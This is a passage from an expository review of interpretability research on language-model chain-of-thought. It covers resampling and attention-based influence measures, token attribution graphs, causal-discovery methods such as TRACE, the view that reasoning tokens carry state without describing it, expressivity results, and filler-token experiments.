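Longer texts offer a better test because a model can change its answer partway through. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The team used three methods to look for "thought anchors", sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the text.

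The first was resampling. For each sentence, the team generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started again just before it. From the second group they used only those whose replacement sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, which they measured with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The sentence's importance was the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers. For example, if there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time with the sentence and 20% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33.

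Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the most influence by this measure, and calculations had less. When the team instead used an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, calculations changed the answer most. The two results are compatible. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but the model may have been bound to do it once it chose a plan, so resampling attributes the influence to the plan.

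One solution shows the difference. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal. It eventually gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so needs 19 bits. The expected accuracy of the continuations had been falling since sentence 6, and it rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer missed this turning point because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

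For their second method, the team looked at attention and found that some attention heads, which they called receiver heads, keep concentrating on a few earlier sentences throughout the rest of the text. These heads mostly focused on the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads chosen at random. Again, these sentences tended to be plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work.

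Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but that information may have no effect on the output. Bogdan and colleagues therefore disabled receiver heads to test whether they matter. The model has 1,920 heads. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but disabling 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. The experiment shows that receiver heads are somewhat more useful than others, but not that the sentences they favour are the important ones. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its score. An early sentence, for example, competes with fewer others for attention.

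The third method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predicted probabilities change in each later sentence. Since the later text stays the same, this estimates a direct effect, whereas resampling measures a total effect. In the base-16 problem, the method found links that a reader would probably also infer. It linked the early decision to check the 20-bit answer to the later discovery that the two answers disagreed, and that discovery to the model's attempt to explain the disagreement. It also linked the decimal value 419,430 to the sentences in which the model decided to check the conversion and then confirmed it.

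Across the 20 solutions, however, the methods agreed only weakly. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two methods rank everything in the same order. Suppression and resampling averaged a rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Receiver-head scores correlated at 0.22 with resampling and 0.19 with suppression. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlations were also positive in nearly every solution, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a rank correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other. The methods also clearly disagree about some sentences, such as those that check earlier work, which receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little importance under resampling.

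The general pattern, that plans and doubts matter most, has held up better than the individual arrows. The team found it again when they repeated the resampling experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had also trained to reason. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head method to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series and found that many of the influential sentences were about planning or self-reflection. All of these models learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, so the agreement may partly reflect their common training.

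*ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides a harder test of the links between reasoning steps. Its dataset contains about 1,300 reasoning texts, with labels showing which earlier steps each step uses and how, such as a premise or an objection. People labelled some of the texts and an automated system labelled the rest. In competition mathematics solutions by the model QwQ-32B, suppression scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than guessing that each step depends on the steps closest to it.

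This result casts doubt on whether a graph of measured influence can show the structure of an argument, but the reason for the mismatch is unclear. Suppression may be a poor measure over long distances, or the network may depend on steps that aren't premises in the written argument. The labels describe how the text reads, and nobody has shown that they describe how the model produced it. *ReasoningFlow* also uses the labels to trace mistakes, and finds that 79.6% of incorrect steps have no path to the final answer. Such steps can still affect what the model writes next. In the base-16 problem, the mistaken answer of 20 bits isn't part of the argument for 19, but it prompted the model to check its work.

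Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take a more direct approach to finding the arrows in a single text. They treat the log-probability of each step as a linear function of which earlier steps are present:

average log-probability of step t = γ + sum over earlier steps s of β(s, t) × present(s)

where present(s) is 1 if step s is in the text and 0 if it is missing. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one step at a time, runs the model on what remains, and fits the coefficients β, which serve as the weights of the arrows. In the basic version, without the optional penalty on large coefficients, β(s, t) is simply the fall in the log-probability of step t when step s is missing. If that average is −0.4 with the step and −1.1 without it, the arrow has a weight of 0.7.

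Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with attention suppression by perturbing the steps each method ranked highest and measuring the effect on the model's output. AttriCoT did better on all five datasets and four models they tried, by up to 15–30% on simple word problems. It also takes less computation than resampling, which generates hundreds of continuations for every sentence, because the number of runs AttriCoT needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

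### What the weights leave out

Some of the choices that make these graphs readable also cause difficulties. In CAGE, dividing each row by its sum makes the weights on a generated token's parents add up to 1, even if no earlier token had much effect. Raw scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 1.4 become weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and so do scores a thousand times smaller. When the model solving the base-16 problem writes that 2¹⁸ is 262,144, the earlier text explains why it recalls this fact, but the number itself comes largely from what the network learned in training. The graph has no node for the network's parameters, so it assigns all the credit to the text.

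Walker and Ewetz reply that without this step the sums can explode, leaving one sentence with nearly all the influence. Removing it did make the results worse in their experiments with the perturbation method. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the area under the probability curve, for which lower is better, rose from 0.186 to 0.212. But the area fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, when they combined attention with integrated gradients, which contradicts their claim that relaxing the constraints "consistently degrades performance". That difference is tiny, but it means the case for normalising depends on the attribution method. A simple remedy would be to show the size of the raw scores next to the normalised weights.

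By setting negative scores to zero, CAGE also loses information about what a sentence makes less likely. In another problem from Bogdan and colleagues, the model had to compare how many 4s and 8s appear in the page numbers of a book. Once it had written down a total for the 4s, it was 22 percentage points less likely to go back and check the hundreds place. That is an important fact about how it reached its answer, which was wrong, but CAGE can't draw an arrow for it. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative weights make the totals unstable, because the signs flip from one step to the next and influences cancel out. But cancelling can be correct, since a sentence that makes an answer more likely by one route and less likely by another may have a total effect close to zero. AttriCoT allows negative coefficients but avoids the instability because it doesn't multiply them along routes.

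Adding and multiplying weights also assumes that influences combine in a simple way. In the fire and smoke example, following the arrows can give 0.42 where the true total effect is 0.69. Reasoning texts often repeat themselves, which causes a related problem. If a model writes the same result twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so each gets a weight near zero. A linear model then implies that removing both would also change nothing, when it could ruin the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a case of this in which interventions on single steps revealed little about the steps' importance, and concludes that the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. Bogdan and colleagues list the same issue as a limitation of their work, and some of them returned to it in *Thought Branches* (2025), which resamples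 repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the arrows depend on the attribution method. In Walker and Ewetz's coverage test, CAGE with integrated gradients scored 0.635 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best result of all, and 0.151 on the 8-billion-parameter version, the worst. With context length probing, the larger model scored slightly higher, at 0.502 against 0.483. For the larger model, two versions of the same graph, drawn for the same kind of problem, therefore differ on which sentences the answer came from. This is partly because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while perturbation measures the effect of losing a whole sentence. But someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs a reason to prefer one method, which the graph itself doesn't provide.

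Walker and Ewetz take CAGE's success in the tests as a sign that it better captures the model's "causal reasoning", though they don't offer it as a direct reading of the network's computation or intend its linear sums to approximate everything a transformer does. The tests support the narrower claim that following influence through the written steps helps identify which parts of the prompt affected the output. Wei and colleagues more carefully separate the effect of one written step on another from the mechanisms by which the network's representation of one thought affects its representation of the next, and they study only the first.

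## The view that dependencies among tokens record the statistics of text

A language model learns by predicting text that already exists. At each position in a training document, the network gives a probability to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise it. If P is the distribution the documents come from and Q is the network's distribution, the average loss per token is

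loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

D is the KL divergence. H(P) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable each token would be even to someone who knew P exactly. Training can reduce D but can't change H(P). D reaches zero when the network gives every continuation the same probability as the source does.

The best argument for treating a token graph as a record of statistics is that the training loss measures only how well the network's predicted distribution matches that of the text, and has no term for how the network arrives at its probabilities. If changing "fire" to "fight" makes "smoke" less likely, the simplest explanation is that people write about smoke less often after fights than after fires. A graph of many such dependencies then describes the source of the text, and the network only as an imitator of that source.

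Matching these statistics may require more than learning which tokens tend to appear together. A network that assigns high probability to the correct answers to sums it has never seen has matched the statistics of arithmetic text, and it probably had to do some arithmetic to match them. Developers also train many models further by rewarding correct answers, after which the models' distributions no longer match that of any text people wrote.

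### Whether the loss has a direction

Reasoning runs from premises to conclusions, and the arrows in a token graph run from earlier tokens to later ones. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the loss favours neither direction. He shows that for any network trained on a corpus, there is a counterpart with exactly the same loss on that corpus with every string reversed. The counterpart has a relabelled vocabulary and, if necessary, flipped position numbers. The result assumes that the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, splits the reversed text in the same places. He concludes that any "arrow of inference" in a chain of thought must come from the data or from later training.

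The proof shows less than this, because it reverses the attention mask as well as the text. A network that reads reversed text from its end is reading the original text from its beginning, so its predictions don't change. An ordinary network trained on reversed text keeps its usual mask, so it has to predict each word from the words that originally followed it.

Suppose a source writes "fire smoke" half the time and "cigar smoke" the other half. In forward order, the first word is equally likely to be "fire" or "cigar", and the second is always "smoke". In backward order, "smoke" always comes first, and the next word is equally likely to be "fire" or "cigar". The total uncertainty is one bit in either order, as the chain rule of probability requires, but a network trained to predict the text forwards learns what follows "fire", while one trained to predict it backwards learns what precedes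 "smoke".

Sahasrabudhe accepts that real text differs statistically from its reversal, but argues that the training loss is insensitive to the difference. Yet if a source never contains "smoke fire", a network that matched it perfectly would never write that either, so it would have learned the asymmetry in full. His position paper reports no experiments, and its argument supports only the modest claim that the loss does not inherently reward putting premises before conclusions. If mathematicians always wrote their proofs backwards, the same training would produce a model that did so too, and the arrows in its token graphs would run from conclusions to premises.

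### Are chains of thought only correlational?

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) argue more directly in *CausalFlip* that chain of thought is "essentially correlational instead of causal", because the model draws each step from a distribution conditioned on the question and the previous steps.

Dependencies among tokens can be causal even though the model learned them from the statistics of text. The model's distribution over the next token is the same whether it generated the complete prefix or was given it, so this distribution also gives the effect of intervening on the prefix. If changing a written step changes the answer, the step is a cause of the answer, however the network learned to respond that way. The statistical view makes more sense when applied to what models know about causes in the world. A model may answer causal questions by relying on which words occur together, and the benchmark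 that Wang and colleagues built tests for this.

The benchmark pairs similar questions that have opposite answers. In one pair, the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is "No". The other asks whether the monsoon will cause both, and the answer is "Yes". One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that gave each test question the answer to its paired training question would get every one wrong. Other pairs involve chains, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, and colliders, where X and Y both cause Z.

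The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways. One version learned only from the answers, and another from written steps followed by the answers. For a third version, the training procedure gradually stopped scoring the steps, to encourage the network to do the reasoning internally. This was their accuracy on 1,000 test questions of each kind:

| | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
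|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Steps gradually unscored | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on written steps helped a great deal with two of the three structures, which counts against the claim that such steps are merely correlational. But it doesn't show that the answers depended on the steps, because the team didn't edit the steps to see whether the answers changed. The version in which the steps gradually stopped being scored did about as well or better, so much of the benefit may come from what the network learned in training rather than from having the steps written out.

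Wang and colleagues base their criticism mainly on another experiment, in which they put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on written steps and by 9 points for the model whose steps were gradually left unscored. They infer that the first model relies more on surface meaning. But the passage was part of the training data, so the model may have learned less because its examples were partly filler. And if irrelevant words do change a model's answers, they cause those answers, and the objection that they are bad reasons for them is a separate one.

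### Co-occurrence and conditional dependence

The statistical view has a weak and a strong version, which differ in the statistics they say the graph records. In the weak version, the graph records how often pairs of words occur together. In the earlier example of a common cause, suppose half of all prompts are about an alarm and half about a village fête. For a given prompt, mentions of fire and smoke are independent, and each has probability 0.8 if the prompt is about an alarm and 0.1 if it is about a fête. Overall, 45% of replies mention fire and 45% mention smoke. If the two were unrelated across all replies, about 20% would mention both, but 32.5% do.

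Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of this excess. It is the logarithm of the pair's observed frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance. Here the PMI is ln(0.325/0.2025), or about 0.47, which suggests an arrow from "fire" to "smoke". Among the alarm prompts alone, the two words appear together 64% of the time, which is exactly the 0.8 × 0.8 expected by chance. There is no excess among the fête prompts either, so "fire" carries no information about "smoke" once the prompt is known.

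Conditional mutual information measures what remains after taking the history into account. If T is whether a certain event happens, E is whether an earlier one did, and H is everything before E, then

I(T; E | H) = average over E and H of D(P(T | E, H) ‖ P(T | H))

The conditional mutual information is zero when knowing E never changes the probability of T. For example, suppose that, given a car's history, a battery fault has a 50% chance. A power warning follows 80% of the time after a fault and 20% of the time otherwise. If we don't know whether there was a fault, the probability of a warning is 50%. The conditional mutual information is then 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69.

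Estimating this by counting doesn't work for long sequences, because almost every history occurs only once. An autoregressive model solves the problem by giving a probability for the next token after any history. TRACE, Math and Lienhart's method for finding causes in event logs, is based on this idea.

### How TRACE and seq2cause draw a graph

The user trains an autoregressive model on many logs, or takes an existing one, and leaves it unchanged. To test for an arrow between neighbouring events in a new log, TRACE compares the model's probability for the later event with and without conditioning on the earlier one. It averages the result over histories sampled from the model and draws an arrow if the average exceeds a threshold.

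For events further apart, TRACE also has to remove the influence of the events in between. It replaces them with random ones, drawn for instance uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and repeats the comparison many times to estimate the direct effect averaged over these replacements. Finally, TRACE merges events of the same type, so that an arrow from one battery fault to one power warning becomes an arrow between the two types.

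In seq2cause, Math extended the method to find the causes of final outcomes, such as a breakdown, and to combine evidence from thousands of sequences. For a whole dataset, seq2cause adds an arrow only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than the length of the arrow's description. With 1,000 event types, naming a cause and an effect takes 2 × ln 1000, or about 13.8 nats. Another term raises the threshold to allow for errors in the model's probabilities.

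Inferring causes in the world from these statistics requires that the log omit no common cause, that causes come before their effects in the log, and that every real arrow leave a conditional dependence large enough to detect. Math and Lienhart tested TRACE on incomplete histories by corrupting up to half of the events or deleting them at random. With 40% of the history corrupted, over 80% of the arrows it drew were still correct, although it missed more of the real ones. Neither test included a lasting common cause missing from the log.

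Random intermediate events work better in a synthetic log, where any event can follow any other, than in prose. Random words between "fire" and "smoke" might produce "fire marmalade seventeen of smoke", and a model with a low average loss on normal text may still assign inaccurate probabilities after text like that.

### How accurate the model has to be

Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, the title under which they presented TRACE at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describe a "duality between sequence prediction and causal discovery". They mean that reducing the ordinary training loss also reduces an upper limit on the error in the graph. If ε is the largest allowed divergence between the true next-event distribution and the model's, the limit on the error in the conditional mutual information is

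2δ ln 2 + 2(1 + δ) h(δ / (1 + δ)), where δ = √(ε/2)

and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The proof turns the divergence into a limit δ on how far any probability can be off, then uses a known inequality to limit the resulting error in an entropy. The factor of 2 appears because conditional mutual information is the difference between two entropies.

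The limit shrinks to zero as the model improves, but it is very loose. At ε = 0.05, the value reported for the main test of TRACE, the limit is about 1.14 nats, while the quantity being estimated can't exceed 0.69 nats. The theorem guarantees detection only for arrows whose strength is more than twice the limit, so it covers no arrows at this level of accuracy and can't cover any until ε falls below about 0.0023.

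Math tightens the limit by counting only the part of the model's error that concerns the event being tested. For a typical event among 1,000 types, he puts the new limit at 0.053 nats (the formula gives about 0.07). But an event that happens once in a thousand steps has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, which is the most information anything can provide about it on average, so the guarantee still doesn't apply.

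Math and Lienhart found that the method works best with a threshold far below the theoretical limit, and they used 0.00003 nats in their main comparison. They take this to mean that typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, which is plausible. The theorem doesn't cover models of the quality they tested, so the evidence for TRACE comes from its test results.

### What the tests showed

The main test used synthetic sequences of 64 events drawn from 1,000 types. Math and Lienhart trained a small model with the Llama architecture on the sequences and compared several ways of getting a graph. Precision is the share of the drawn arrows that are correct, recall is the share of the correct arrows that the method draws, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score:

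| Method | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Granger-style comparison | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gradient-based saliency | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Attention weights | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Granger-style method uses the same model as TRACE but measures only how much the earlier event changes the probability of the later one. It is named after the economist Clive Granger, who tested whether one series of data helps to predict another. Saliency multiplies gradients by inputs, and Shapley values average an event's contribution over many subsets of the others. The attention weights came from a separate model, BERT, which the team trained on the same data. Walker and Ewetz also use attention and gradients in building some of the graphs they draw with CAGE, so the low precision of attention and gradients here is a reason for caution about those graphs.

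The team determined which arrows were correct by intervening on the process that had generated the sequences. They replaced an event with a random one, measured how far the distribution of a later event shifted, and counted an arrow if the average KL divergence over 10 replacements exceeded 0.05. This is a proper causal standard, which they could apply because they had built the process themselves. TRACE estimates something similar, also using KL divergence and random replacement, whereas saliency and attention measure something else. Part of TRACE's advantage may therefore come from being scored against a definition close to its own.

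Descriptions of the synthetic process conflict. In the February 2026 preprint, Math and Lienhart call it linear. Each past event adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible next event, independently of other past events, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The abstract for the ICML version describes the models as nonlinear, as does Math, whose formula adds a small neural network that lets past events interact. Yet his results for TRACE's task and for the methods compared with it match the preprint's, including the variation across ten runs, and he doesn't explain why. Two different processes are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one description is probably wrong.

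This matters because words interact a great deal. In the barn example, a clause about smoke affects the answer more after "fight" than after "fire". Conditional mutual information can detect interactions in principle, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is safest to treat the score of 0.91 as a result for processes without interactions.

The clearest evidence against simple co-occurrence comes from another of Math's tests, which combined 50,000 synthetic sequences into one graph. Pairwise PMI found 91.6% of the real arrows, but only 5.6% of the arrows it drew were real. With its correction for model error, seq2cause found 54.6% of the real arrows, and 81.5% of the arrows it drew were real. PMI still did worse with the best possible threshold, chosen by looking at the right answers.

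Without that correction, seq2cause's precision fell to 4.2%, lower than PMI's. Small errors in the model's probabilities add up over thousands of sequences until nearly every pair seems connected. Conditioning on the history therefore improves on counting pairs only if the method also accounts for the model's errors.

Neither TRACE nor seq2cause has been tested on natural language. The only real data came from vehicle logs, which contain 29,100 types of event. Experts had marked which events caused each of 474 kinds of failure. On single logs, Math reports a precision of 58.2% and a recall of 35.5%, which may understate the method's accuracy because some of the experts' lists were incomplete. These scores cover only arrows from events to failures. The vehicle studies give example graphs but no scores for arrows between events, which are the counterpart of arrows between tokens. This evidence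 only weakly supports Math's claim that "every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine".

### Whether transformers learn the right independencies

A graph based on conditional dependence is only as accurate as what the model has learned about which tokens are independent of each other. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, tested this on synthetic data from mixtures of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one. A mixture contains several chains, and a hidden choice determines which one generates the whole sequence.

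One property Rushing and Gomez-Lavin looked for is Markov exchangeability, which means that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same token and contain the same transitions equally often. For example, ABAA and AABA both start with A and contain one AB, one BA and one AA. They found that transformers learned this property and the relevant conditional independencies, but only in the sense that the models ranked the probabilities correctly, without matching their exact values. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered token sequences if the sequences satisfy the standard causal assumptions.

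The finding is more encouraging for the general idea than for TRACE, whose test uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose the true probability of "smoke" is 0.6 whether or not a certain word came earlier, but the network estimates 0.6 in one case and 0.7 in the other. It correctly ranks "smoke" first both times, but the estimated conditional mutual information is above zero.

Mixtures also show how a graph can misdescribe the source of the text but correctly describe the network. Suppose a fair coin chooses between two chains over the letters A and B. One chain repeats the current letter 90% of the time, and the other repeats it 10% of the time. In both chains, only the current letter affects the next. Yet the chance of another A is 0.82 after "AA" and 0.18 after "BA", because the first two letters are evidence about which chain is running. For anyone who sees only the letters, the first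 letter therefore helps predict the third even when the second is known.

An arrow from the first letter to the third is false as a description of the source, because the hidden choice of chain is a confounder. But a network that has learned these probabilities will change its prediction of the third letter when a researcher changes the first, so the arrow describes a real causal effect in the network.

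### Pietsch on learning from varied text

Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that statistics and causes are not rivals, at least when the statistics come from sufficiently varied text. Language models predict text so well that they seem to have learned causal structure, yet they don't use Pearl's methods or the other standard framework for causal inference. Pietsch's explanation is that they use the older method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill made famous.

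The method compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. If a phenomenon occurs in one case but not the other, that circumstance is relevant to it. Someone in an unfamiliar room can find the switch for the ceiling light this way, by flipping one switch at a time. According to Pietsch, the circumstances in a language model are the earlier tokens and their positions, and the phenomenon is the next token. By training on an enormous range of texts, the network learns which changes in the earlier tokens make a difference to the next one. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" are relevant to "Hund".

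He contrasts this with enumerative induction, in which confidence grows with the number of instances of the same thing. As evidence, he points out that OpenAI sought text from as many domains as possible for its early model GPT-2, and that developers usually delete repeated passages from training data, which would make little sense if repetition were what counted.

The argument is a useful correction to the phrase "only statistics", because a conditional distribution over varied prefixes contains information about what makes a difference to what. But frequency matters more than the argument implies. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so if 70% of otherwise similar passages continue with "smoke", the best prediction is 0.7. The number of instances still affects the prediction after developers remove exact copies.

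The larger difficulty is that the two cases must agree in every other relevant circumstance, a condition Pietsch himself considers crucial. Someone flipping switches can ensure this, but a network comparing two passages can take into account only what the passages contain, and their writers may have known things they didn't write down. In the example of the two chains, no amount of varied text would reveal that the first letter has no effect of its own on the third. Pietsch claims that the structure a model learns represents relationships in the world if developers choose the training texts well, but unwritten common causes make that hard to do.

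### When the model wrote the text

The graph that TRACE or seq2cause recovers describes the process that generated the data. The process behind a vehicle log is the vehicle, while the process behind a language model's reply is the model's own output distribution, provided that the researcher uses the same model to calculate the probabilities.

In that case the most doubtful assumptions hold automatically. The divergence ε is zero because the model perfectly predicts its own probabilities. If the prefix is complete, there is also no hidden common cause.

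The assumption that every real arrow leaves a detectable dependence becomes less safe. If the earlier network, which doubles its written step, always writes "7" for the same question, the conditional mutual information between step and answer is zero. The arrow disappears even though forcing the step to "9" would change the answer. If the network instead wrote "9" by mistake 1% of the time, the measure would be 0.056 nats, and if it did so half the time, 0.69 nats. The network relies on the step equally in all three cases. Because the measure reflects how much the step varies as well as how much it matters, a graph of the model's ordinary statistics can leave out the steps it writes most reliably.

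Interventions on the text avoid this problem, but like TRACE and seq2cause, they cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same probabilities, such as the one that doubles numbers by column addition and the one that uses a memorised list.

TRACE works with any autoregressive architecture, including recurrent networks, which process text by updating a running summary and need no attention. Math and Lienhart count this as an advantage, and for studying vehicles it is. Suppose, though, that someone trained a recurrent network on a transformer's replies until it gave the same probabilities as the transformer after every prefix. TRACE would produce the same graph from both networks, although the recurrent one has no attention heads for the arrows to describe.

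## The view that tokens carry the computation without describing it

Even if a written step influences the answer, the network may not have used it in the sense a reader would give it. Levy and colleagues base their view, State over Tokens, on this possibility. They call the tokens a model writes before its answer "reasoning tokens" and treat them as the state of a computation, which is whatever the next step needs in order to continue. They call the same tokens read as English "reasoning text", which is a reader's interpretation and may be wrong about what the network did.

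### Tokens as state and tokens as text

To separate the two, Levy and colleagues replace the language model with a simple function that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number depends on all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

The function reads the numbers so far, computes the next one and appends it. It needs all of the first five to get the sixth, since 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. But few people would accept "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" as an explanation of how it got 42, because the list leaves out the multiplying and adding that produced the numbers.

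The list can also omit results. A function that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would write 1, 5, 42, and would recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. In another version, the function adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The sequence becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader who assumed these were the computed values would be wrong about all of them, but the function still reports 42 by subtracting 10 from the last number.

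A token graph would look the same for the plain and coded versions. If a researcher raises the fifth number by 1, the sixth rises by 2 in both. The graph correctly shows which tokens influence which, and by how much, but to discover the code, someone would still have to work out the rule connecting the numbers.

Levy and colleagues suggest that prose could work like this too, so that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering. The Catalan example shows that a useful state need not describe the computation it belongs to, but it doesn't show that language models actually use such a code. The team's argument therefore doesn't support their flat statement that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, and the studies they cite found unfaithful text only in particular settings.

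Proponents of this view want researchers to decode the tokens instead of reading them as ordinary text. Researchers would need to learn what determines which results a model writes down, what information the tokens hold at each point, how that information moves along the sequence, and whether the encoding stays the same across problems. Proponents also ask whether one string of tokens could both store the state of a computation well and explain it well. The most useful encoding for continuing a computation may be unreadable, and forcing it into clear English may remove something the computation needs.

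### What generated tokens let a transformer compute

The claim that tokens carry state has a mathematical basis. A transformer has fixed depth, so without intermediate tokens it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Most complexity theorists believe some simple-looking problems lie outside this class, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps.

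Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate tokens add for an input of length n:

| Number of intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
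| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol, which is all the cup problem requires. The network can write down the arrangement of the cups after each swap, so the next pass has to apply only one more swap. The general proof similarly uses one generated token to simulate each step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited, again by using the tokens to store the machine's state.

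These proofs don't require the tokens to be readable. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, and a model could track them with 120 arbitrary symbols as well as with 120 accurate descriptions. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the hidden states.

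The tokens can be arbitrary symbols, but they have to vary with the computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers with blank tokens appended to the input. With a polynomial number of blanks, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Each blank gives the network another position at which to compute, but layer 10 at that position can read only what other positions had computed by layer 9. Generating a token, by contrast, feeds a result from the last layer back into the first.

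### Filler tokens

Blank tokens may still help with problems that split into many small parts the network can solve at the same time. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a task called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because the first digits and the second digits each add up to 10.

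"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports experiments with a 34-million-parameter Llama-style model trained from scratch. Half of its training examples included written sums of pairs, and the other half had dots in their place. When the input lists contained 12 strings, the model answered every test question correctly using only dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, which was close to chance. On a second task, matching pairs, accuracy was 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

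The models were hard to train. When every training example contained dots and none contained written sums, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than when the models answered immediately. Models also mostly failed to learn to use dots when the steps in the written examples depended on earlier steps, as they do in ordinary reasoning. Pfau and colleagues noted that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, got no benefit from filler.

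Some much larger models now benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) on chains of equations with made-up variable names, using prompts that included five examples containing filler. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The benefit varied by task, and DeepSeek gained only 3 percentage points when it had to recall two facts and add them. On a simpler addition task, dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

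Brauer and colleagues also took the keys and values stored at the dots in one equation problem and copied them into a second problem with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer changed 35% of the time, but it matched the first problem's answer only 6% of the time. The hidden states at the dots therefore contained information that affected the answer.

These experiments fit only half of Levy and colleagues' view, because the dots neither describe the computation nor carry it. A fixed row of dots is the same for every problem, so everything specific to a problem in the hidden states at the dots must come from the question. Replacing the dots with letters would probably change little, so a token graph based on such edits would have only weak arrows from the dots to the answer, even though part of the computation happened at those positions.

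### Training on the wrong traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write what looks like detailed reasoning about the wrong problem. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells the algorithm considers and their costs. A* has exact rules, so a program could check every line of the trace.

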